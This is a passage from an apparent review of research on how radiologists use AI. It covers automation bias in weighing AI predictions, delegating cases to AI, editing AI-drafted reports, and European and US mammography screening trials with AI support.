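Radiologists who give AI too little weight on average can still be misled by a very wrong prediction, so these results don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice. In the example above, if the AI wrongly predicted 90 percent, the same formula would move the radiologist from 20 to about 45 percent, leaving her almost undecided even though she gave the AI only a quarter of full weight.

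Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 of the experiment's radiologists and 15 findings. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 17 points (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 24). These large AI errors had little influence on the overall result because they affected only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points.

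Agarwal's experiment tests whether radiologists get the full benefit of an AI that makes an ordinary mix of right and wrong predictions. Experiments on over-reliance include many more wrong predictions. The same radiologists can follow bad advice and neglect good advice, as those in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment did.

Some of the disagreement is about what "automation bias" means. Agarwal and colleagues use the term for giving the AI more weight than one's own reading. In the mammography studies, it means following wrong advice, which a radiologist can easily do without giving the AI that much weight.

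The form of the advice may also matter. A probability lets a radiologist move part of the way toward the AI, while a BI-RADS grade or the word "Normal" is a complete answer to accept or reject. This could also explain why different errors did harm in different studies. In the mammography experiments, experienced readers were hurt most when the AI missed a cancer. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' error rose by about 3 points when AI predictions were 20 to 40 points too high, and fell by about 3 when they were 20 to 40 points too low. But an AI that gives 60 percent to a finding the specialists put at 90 still draws attention to it, unlike a missing mark. Yu and colleagues also warn against treating this pattern as causal, because the AI's errors were related to other features of the cases.

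### Which radiologists gained from AI

In Agarwal's main analysis, 48 percent of radiologists did better with AI. A hospital could give the tool only to those who would benefit if it could identify them in advance. But Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict who gained. Radiologists who made more errors on their own did not consistently gain more from the AI either. The best unaided readers were generally still the best when everyone had it.

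Earlier studies may have found that weaker readers benefit most because of a statistical artifact. A score from one session is partly luck, as with Povyakalo's finding about the best CAD readers. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, a radiologist who was merely unlucky without AI will look like a weak reader whom the AI helped. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship between skill and improvement.

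The same problem may affect one of Agarwal's own results. The AI seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure when reading alone and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. The researchers sorted these cases by the same unaided readings they used as the baseline, so chance errors in those readings could produce part of the pattern. The split by the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem, because chance errors in a radiologist's reading don't affect the AI's prediction.

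Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a possible predictor in the data from all 227 radiologists. He scored their answers on 15 findings as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most of these findings are rare. He then measured calibration, which is how close a radiologist's average confidence was to her accuracy. Someone who is 90 percent confident on average and right 90 percent of the time is well calibrated.

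Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about 0.7 percentage points more from AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained about 0.5 points more. Better calibration plausibly helps because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong has a better idea of when to take advice.

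The evidence for calibration is thin. Calibration was predictive only in combination with accuracy, and another common measure of calibration gave no significant result. When Martin weighted every radiologist equally, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). He did not register the analysis in advance, and a gain of half a percentage point would be too small for a hospital to use in choosing who gets AI.

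### Leaving each case to the AI or to the radiologist

Since radiologists combined the two readings badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital would do better to keep them apart. They calculated a policy that looks at the AI's prediction for each case and chooses among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × (expected decision errors) + cost of the radiologist's time.

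Here m is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. A false alarm counts as about half a miss, the typical trade-off in the radiologists' own follow-up decisions. A radiologist's reading costs $10 per patient, and the AI's costs nothing.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Having a radiologist use the AI's prediction was rarely the best choice. When the AI gave a high probability that the finding was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it.

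Radiologists reading alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to 12.4 missed opacities per 100 cases. The most accurate division of cases between people and AI reduced those errors and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining the evidence. If they combined it perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI once a miss costs more than $100. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21 percent of cases alone, because a perfect reader would only spend time agreeing with it. Training that taught radiologists to combine the two readings well would therefore remove most of the reason for keeping the readings separate.

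### How far the delegation result holds

The policy deals with one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI rules out an opacity, a radiologist who still has to look for a broken rib must open the image anyway, and most of the saving disappears. To handle whole X-rays alone, the AI would have to be good at detecting everything that matters on them. CheXpert was better than 89 percent of radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but better than only 43 percent at detecting pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung, which can be an emergency. The result applies more easily where the AI checks for only one condition, as in breast screening programs that let it clear low-risk scans.

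The AI's lead also depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI was better than only 43 or 48 percent of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. A standard made from the participants' own opinions favors the participants, so the specialists are probably the better guide. The AI's average effect on radiologists also changed with the standard. AI reduced their error by about 3 percent when measured against the specialists' average probabilities, without rounding to yes or no, but increased it by about 9 percent when measured against the opinions of participants who had read without the history. The claim that AI made no difference on average is therefore safer than any exact figure.

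CheXpert dates from 2019 and used only the image. A more accurate AI would probably make fewer uncertain predictions, which would leave fewer cases for radiologists to read alone. An AI that also used the clinical history would reduce the advantage radiologists had in this experiment. Both changes would strengthen the case for letting the AI decide alone, unless radiologists became better at using it.

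The participants may have given the AI too little weight because they had little chance to learn its strengths. They saw 50 examples beforehand, but a radiologist in a hospital may use the same tool for years and find out what happened to some of the patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists in one American health system after it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 30 percent of the scans it flagged in the first year, and on about 12 percent by the second. They disagreed with its negative results only 2 to 3 percent of the time throughout.

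The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not have an independent verdict on every scan. Either way, the weight of 0.26 applies to people new to a particular AI, and it could rise a great deal with practice. Agarwal's experiment did not test whether long use changes how well radiologists read without AI, so it is not evidence for or against deskilling.

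Under the delegation policy, radiologists would also know that the AI had been unsure about any case they received, which might make them more careful or make them expect disease. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people did better when they knew that an AI had passed them a case but did not see its prediction. The paper proposes a system that decides both whether to ask a person and what to show them. In the paper's tests, which included recorded readings by radiologists, the system did at least as well as the methods it was compared with.

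CheXpert gave only probabilities, and the radiologists had to enter their own numbers. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI-drafted report has to delete or rewrite its sentences, and if she changes nothing, the AI's reading is issued under her name.

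## Radiologists who edit reports drafted by AI

In November 2023, Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-based system of 12 hospitals, began a study in which some of its radiologists could start from AI-drafted X-ray reports. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first test they know of such a model in live practice. In this study and later experiments, radiologists finished sooner with a draft, and their signed reports were on average about as accurate as before, or more so. Most researchers judged only the finished reports, so it is harder to say how often radiologists missed an error in the draft.

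### How a model drafts a report

Northwestern's model uses an image encoder to turn the new X-ray, and an earlier one for comparison, into numbers that represent patterns in the images. A text decoder, which is a small language model, then writes the report. It bases each word on those numbers, the words it has already written and a few facts about the examination, such as the body part, the reason for the X-ray and the name of the radiologist who will sign. The name probably helps the model imitate that radiologist's usual wording. The developers trained the model on the hospitals' past reports, so it tends to produce what radiologists there wrote about similar images. A fluent draft can therefore contain errors about the patient.

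The model drafts a report in about three seconds. The radiologist opens the case in her usual reporting software and can choose a template that already contains the draft. She checks the text against the images, changes what she disagrees with and signs. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's report.

As with marks on mammograms, a radiologist can check a false statement in the draft by looking at one place in the image, but to find an omission she has to search the whole image herself.

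### Time and accuracy at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using drafts. Mean documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds (15.5 percent), from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. A comparison group that did not use drafts got no faster over the same period.

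The radiologists chose when to use a draft, and the earlier X-rays were the last ones they had read without one. If they preferred drafts for simple cases, or kept a draft only when it looked right, the study would overestimate how much time drafts save and how safe they are.

For a typical chest X-ray, the radiologists added, deleted or replaced words amounting to 31 percent of the AI draft's length. For other body parts, the figure was 63 percent. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, and the percentages do not show whether the radiologists corrected the errors that mattered.

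Other radiologists rated the accuracy of 800 signed reports without knowing which half came from drafts. They used a four-point scale, from disagreeing with most of the report to agreeing that it covered every finding appropriately. Neither the ratings (p = 0.41) nor the rates of omissions or extraneous content differed significantly between the two groups. Radiologists later added correcting addenda to 17 of the 11,980 reports written from drafts and to 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports.

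Huang's group then tested AI drafts for CT in a study of 52,230 scans from early 2025. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report (Carey 2025, *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*). The share of reports with an addendum again did not change.

### Whether the review could detect copied errors

A reviewer who compared a report with the image could notice a false sentence that the radiologist had left in from the draft, and lower the rating. But the reviewers rated only the signed reports, so their ratings do not show how many drafts contained errors or how many of those errors the radiologists removed. The average rating could also stay the same if drafts caused some errors and prevented others.

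The review was too small to rule out a moderate increase in serious errors. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found critical errors in 3.0 percent of radiologists' own chest X-ray reports at the Mayo Clinic. At that rate, 12 of the 400 Northwestern reports written without drafts would contain a critical error. If drafts raised the number to 18 of 400, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a doubling to 24 would barely reach statistical significance in a simple comparison.

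Like the radiologists, the reviewers were checking finished text against an image, so they could easily overlook the same omissions. They also sometimes disagreed about what counted as an error, giving unanimous ratings to only 61 percent of the reports. Both problems make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

Addenda are an even weaker test, because they include only errors that someone noticed and corrected after the report was signed. About 0.14 percent of Northwestern's reports had an addendum. If serious errors are anywhere near as common at Northwestern as at Mayo, most of them never lead to one.

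In the same study, Huang and colleagues tested whether the text of the drafts could alert staff to an unexpected pneumothorax that needed quick action. Among 97,651 X-rays, radiologists had reported 33 such cases, and the AI system had flagged 24 of them. Most of the other nine were small or uncertain, and the drafts had stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists therefore reported some findings that were missing from the drafts, although the study does not show how many of them had read the draft first. The study treated the signed reports as correct, so if a draft left out a pneumothorax and the radiologist accepted the omission, the X-ray would have been counted as normal rather than as a miss.

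### Errors planted in half the drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which one radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a simulated AI draft and the others from a standard template. The researchers had GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, write the drafts from the scans' original reports and insert one to three errors in half of them. Planting the errors let the researchers know exactly what each reader needed to catch.

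With AI drafts, the median time per report fell 24 percent, from 573 to 435 seconds. The gain varied widely among the three readers. One reader's median fell from 678 to 356 seconds, while another's fell only from 904 to 879, and that reader's mean time rose.

An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report written from a draft (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 per report written from the template (about 11 in 29). With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance.

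Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained planted errors, with between 15 and 45 errors in all. Their figures imply that at most about eight clinically significant errors remained, and some or all of those may have been the readers' own mistakes. Planted errors that the reviewing radiologist considered minor could also have remained without being counted. The pilot therefore suggests that readers did not copy errors indiscriminately, but it does not show how often they caught them.

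Two features of the design affect how readers would handle omissions. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, so false additions stood out while omissions had no highlight. The standard template also described every organ as normal until the reader changed it. A reader who overlooked a small nodule would leave the same false statement that the lungs were clear, whether they started with the template or with a draft that omitted the nodule. The comparison could therefore miss part of the harm from omissions. A reader knows that the template's "normal" is only a default, but may take a draft's "normal" as a sign that the AI had analyzed the organ and detected nothing abnormal.

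The pilot was also easier than real use, because the drafts without planted errors were based on a radiologist's original report and were probably better than a real model's. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

### Faster reading and shared wording

Hong and colleagues tested a real drafting model, AIRead, in a larger experiment that the journal Radiology published in March 2025. Five radiologists reported 758 chest X-rays, first without drafts and then with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In a subset of 258 X-rays, sensitivity rose from 84.3 to 90.8 percent for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and from 77.7 to 87.4 percent for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

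The session with drafts came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers included employees of AIRead's maker and one other company. Still, the gains in sensitivity suggest that the drafts reminded radiologists of findings they would otherwise have left out.

Drafts can also make radiologists' reports more alike, as one X-ray shows. Its draft mentioned "granulomatous calcifications," which are usually harmless remnants of an old infection. Without the draft, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule, a word that may lead to further tests. With it, four of the five used the draft's term and only one still mentioned a nodule. The draft may well have been right, but if it had been wrong, four radiologists would have made the same mistake, and a second opinion from one of them on another's report would not have helped much.

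In a separate experiment with a different model, Hong's group followed five radiologists reading 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds during the experiment (Applied Radiology, *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*), and they accepted a growing share of the drafts without revision (Radiology Business, *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). As with the blood-clot software that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, either justified trust or less careful checking could explain these changes.

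### How good current drafts are

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how many the drafts contain and how many radiologists catch. Sharma and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, measured the quality of drafts by MAIRA-X, a model they trained on 2.4 million chest X-ray studies. Nine radiologists checked AI drafts and the original radiologists' reports against the images, without knowing whether AI or a radiologist had written each one. Three of them reviewed each case. The table shows the results for 561 cases.

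| Share of reports | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| No critical error, after senior radiologists reviewed the disputed cases | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Acceptable without any change | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| At least one missing sentence | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |

The radiologists often disagreed about errors, and only one of the three reviewers noticed more than 80 percent of them. Sharma and colleagues therefore asked the three most senior radiologists to look again at every report in which anyone had found a critical error, meaning one that may affect the patient's care, and to decide by majority. This lowered the critical error rate from 4.6 to 3.1 percent for the AI and from 3.0 to 1.2 percent for the radiologists.

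These figures give a rough estimate of what share of a draft's critical errors a radiologist has to catch to match radiologists working alone, assuming she adds none of her own. On the first set of figures, she has to catch about a third to bring the rate down from 4.6 percent to 3.0 percent. On the senior radiologists' figures, she has to catch about three-fifths to bring it down from 3.1 percent to 1.2 percent. If she catches a smaller share, the final reports will have more critical errors than those radiologists write alone, even if the drafts were almost as good.

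AI drafts were clearly worse than radiologists' reports for missing sentences but only slightly worse for wrong ones. This is unfortunate because omissions are probably harder to notice. The two categories do not exactly match omitted and added findings, because a wrong sentence could describe a disease that was not there, put a real one in the wrong place or state that an abnormal area was normal.

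The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarizes a larger comparison of AI and radiologists' chest X-ray reports that separates false additions from missed findings more directly. Reviewers found false additions in 11.3 percent of AI reports and 9.7 percent of radiologists' reports. Missed findings were more common, at 18.5 percent for AI and 17.8 percent for radiologists. These percentages are far higher than the critical error rates at Mayo, probably in part because they include minor errors.

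AI drafts of chest X-ray reports have improved quickly. In earlier work by Tanno and colleagues, AI reports averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors each, compared with 0.10 in the original reports, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. MAIRA-X drafts averaged 0.06 critical errors each, compared with 0.03 in the radiologists' reports from the same study, though the two studies used different cases and reviewers.

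A model can draft good reports on average and still miss serious problems. MAIRA-X was poor at recognizing misplaced tubes and catheters, which often need immediate correction. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every tube on the image themselves, but this would take up some of the time a draft saves. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* (August 2026) reported a test of six other models that draft reports or describe images. The best model detected 27 percent of lung nodules and the worst less than 1 percent. A radiologist who used such a draft to decide where to look would miss most nodules.

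AI drafts for more complicated scans are also worse than the original reports. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged AI and original reports for liver MRI without knowing which were which. They accepted 75 and 70 percent of the AI reports, compared with 95 and 100 percent of the originals. In one example, the model correctly described two lesions but also reported a third, which it called probably cancerous, that did not exist.

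### What later studies measured

In November 2026, Aidoc released the largest comparison of finished reports written with and without drafts from its AI tool First Read, which has the FDA's breakthrough designation. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started from a draft. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4 percent of CT reports written with drafts and 4.4 percent of those written without, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 percent.

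The study is large enough to count as evidence that drafts don't make reports worse overall, though its results are preliminary and come from the tool's maker. It does not report what share of draft errors radiologists caught. The signed CT reports had an error rate of 2.4 percent. If radiologists added no errors of their own, they caught a fifth of the important draft errors if 3 percent of drafts contained one, or four-fifths if 12 percent did.

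In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who could copy and edit AI reports said their average time per CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. They also said they had missed no findings in their own initial review. These answers don't settle whether the drafts misled them, because radiologists cannot report a finding they never noticed, and the study did not compare their answers with an independent reading.

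In a randomized trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those cases (77.5 percent) and was correct in 26.

The pathologists had also diagnosed the same cases without AI, and in most of the 93 cases they had apparently been wrong then too. They did worse with AI in only 32 of the 5,264 cases, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Counting how often specialists accept a wrong answer therefore exaggerates the harm unless researchers also know what the specialists would have concluded alone. The 77.5 percent figure does not apply to radiology, because accepting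 or rejecting one diagnosis is a different task from editing a page of findings.

Radiologists miss some errors even when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which readers searched 200 reports for errors, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0 percent. Radiologists who edit AI drafts also have to examine the images, and most of the drafts will have no serious error.

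### Software that checks a signed report

A hospital can also have the radiologist read the image and sign her report first, then use software to look for disagreements between the report and the image. Her reading stays independent because the AI can only prompt a correction afterward. This doesn't save her time, but the software can point out findings she omitted, and she doesn't have to check an AI draft for omissions.

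Topff and colleagues (2024) evaluated this kind of check on 25,104 chest X-rays in two hospitals and found clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1 percent of them. The true share was probably higher, because the check could not catch anything that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. The Mayo figures of 1.2 to 3.0 percent for critical errors also suggest a higher share, although they include wrong statements as well as omissions.

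Other software checks only the report's text. In the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 82.7 percent of the inserted errors, about as many as the less senior readers did, and took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 for the fastest person. A text-only check can detect that the findings mention the left lung and the conclusion the right, but not that both omit a tumor. The same review describes ATARI, a prototype that looks for left-right confusions. Its accuracy was 97.4 percent using the text and 98.3 percent when it also used the image.

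This order also has a risk, because a radiologist who knows that software will check her signed report may search less carefully, as some apparently did with CAD. If she does, the check will correct some of the resulting errors but not those the software also misses.

### The missing count

This evidence still lacks a count of the draft errors that radiologists miss in live use, with omissions and additions reported separately. Northwestern's system already stores the drafts and the signed reports, but researchers would also need someone who had not seen the draft to read each image, to find errors that the draft and the signed report share.

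Measuring how often radiologists catch critical errors in AI drafts would require many cases, because such errors are rare. At the 3.1 percent rate that the senior Mayo radiologists found, the drafts used for 400 reports in Northwestern's review would have contained only about 12 critical errors. If radiologists had caught six of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. Ten thousand drafts would contain about 310 critical errors, enough to estimate the catch rate to within six percentage points. Researchers could use fewer cases by planting errors in drafts for real patients, but that would put patients at risk unless another radiologist read each image before the report went out.

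## Breast screening with AI in practice, and why laboratory error rates look worse

Missed findings are easier to count in breast screening than in report drafting, because many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years and doctors then record them in cancer registries. Research teams in Sweden, Germany, Spain and the United States have compared screening with and without AI in more than 600,000 women. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in the three European studies, and about as many as before at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. In the Nottingham experiment, by contrast, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI had missed. Both findings can be right, because in practice AI seldom misses a cancer that a radiologist would have found.

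### How the Swedish trial worked

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it was randomized. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women at four sites to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas.

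Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but its marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they turned them on. The researchers told them to do this only at the end of their own reading, and to recall any woman in roughly the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read, so differences in ability between radiologists cannot easily explain the results.

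With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. Without it, they found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. The detection rate was 29 percent higher with AI (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The number of readings fell by 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248.

The radiologists often overrode the software, recalling only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. They seem to have been comfortable dismissing alerts, as the experienced readers in the laboratory were.

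### Interval cancers in the Swedish trial

A higher detection rate does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and 23 of the 76 were still confined to where they began. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (The Lancet, January 2026).

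The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 women) and the standard group had 1.76 (about 93), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test. The difference of 11 women could easily be chance, so the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

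Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would still have been about 78 percent. Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it is partly misleading if some of them were harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

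The interval cancer results limit how much harm automation bias could have done. If low scores had led radiologists to overlook many visible cancers, interval cancers should have risen in the AI group, where most women's scans had only one reader, but they did not. However, the trial compared two whole procedures, so radiologists could still have missed more of the cancers that the AI scored low while finding more of those it scored high.

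### A warning that appears after the radiologist has decided

The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening program. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and in the AI group at least one used software from the company Vara.

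Vara's software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57 percent of the total, as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The makers of CAD had asked radiologists to read first and look at the marks afterward, but Vara's software enforced that order for its alerts.

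The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were slightly lower with AI.

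The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious mammograms in the group without AI. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjusted result in several ways and it held up, but it is still less certain than the result of a randomized trial.

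PRAIM also offers rare evidence of how radiologists respond in practice when the AI wrongly calls a mammogram normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms the software had tagged as normal. In the group without AI, they found 25 among 107,164. At the rate without AI, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tag may have led them to miss as many as 16 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such tags "may exploit automation bias", though they mention this as a way to reduce unnecessary recalls.

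The tag may not have caused the difference, because the counts are small enough for chance to explain much of it and are not adjusted for how radiologists chose their cases. Radiologists using AI also sent slightly more of the normal-tagged mammograms for discussion with colleagues than those not using it (5.2 percent against 5.1) and recalled slightly more of the women (1.2 percent against 1.1). If they had stopped looking carefully, both figures should have been lower. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert, but clearly normal mammograms probably take less time anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI.

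Even if the tag caused all 16 losses, the alerts led radiologists to find far more cancers than that. But PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it does not show how many cancers both radiologists and the AI missed.

### Mammograms that no radiologist read

If radiologists find so few cancers among the mammograms an AI calls normal, a screening program could stop having them read those mammograms. Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested this in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a trial with 31,301 women. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI. In a parallel procedure, the AI system Transpara scored the same mammogram first. Mammograms that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

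The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 63.6 percent and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8 percent, which exceeded the researchers' limit for an acceptable increase.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI procedure found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI procedure missed. Of those 24, the AI had scored 11 as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI procedure had looked at them. Radiologists must have read the other 13 with AI support and decided against recall. Automation bias might explain those 13 misses, but two pairs of radiologists will often disagree about a subtle cancer even without AI.

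On its page *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares the 11 unread cancers with the 54 that standard reading missed. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favors the AI procedure.

The 11 unread cancers are useful for judging automation bias because a radiologist who always accepted the AI's low-risk rating would have missed the same 11, or about 3.5 per 10,000 women screened. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report a similar result from a Norwegian study, where leaving low-risk mammograms unread could have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening.

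These figures count only cancers that radiologists found. A cancer appears in neither column if the AI scored the mammogram low and the two radiologists reading without AI also missed it. The Córdoba trial could not assess interval cancers because each woman went through both procedures.

### One reader per scan at Johns Hopkins

In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so no second reader can catch what the first overlooks. Emily Ambinder and colleagues studied this setting at Johns Hopkins, as Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. They compared 21,630 women screened in 2022 and 2023, before the hospital introduced the AI system Transpara, with 24,520 screened afterward, in 2024 and 2025. All had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several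 angles.

The recall rate was 12.3 percent before AI and 12.8 percent after (p = 0.13). Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before and 7.0 after (p = 0.69). The table compares these results with the European ones.

| Study | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Women recalled, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two | One or two | 5.0 and 6.4 | 1.9% and 2.1% |
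| PRAIM, Germany (adjusted) | Two | Two | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.8% and 3.7% |
| Córdoba, Spain | Two | None or two | 6.3 and 7.3 | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| Johns Hopkins, US | One | One | 6.7 and 7.0 | 12.3% and 12.8% |

The Johns Hopkins study was too small to show that AI had no effect. It included about 145 cancers before AI and 171 after, so the true change in the detection rate could plausibly be anything from a 17 percent fall to a 30 percent rise, which includes the 29 percent increase in Sweden. The researchers also compared different women in different years, and other things at the hospital may have changed.

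There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain at Johns Hopkins. Its radiologists recalled about six times as many women as the Swedish ones, so they were probably already catching some cancers that readers who recall fewer women would miss. Tomosynthesis may also reduce the gain. In Córdoba, the AI procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary digital mammograms, but detection barely changed on tomosynthesis.

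AI can help even when a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a South Korean study, radiologists reading alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The Radiology Business article *AI bolsters breast radiologists' cancer detection rate, real world study finds* describes a US study of more than 100,000 examinations in which detection also rose without more recalls. That study was retrospective, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection Without Increasing Recall Rate*.

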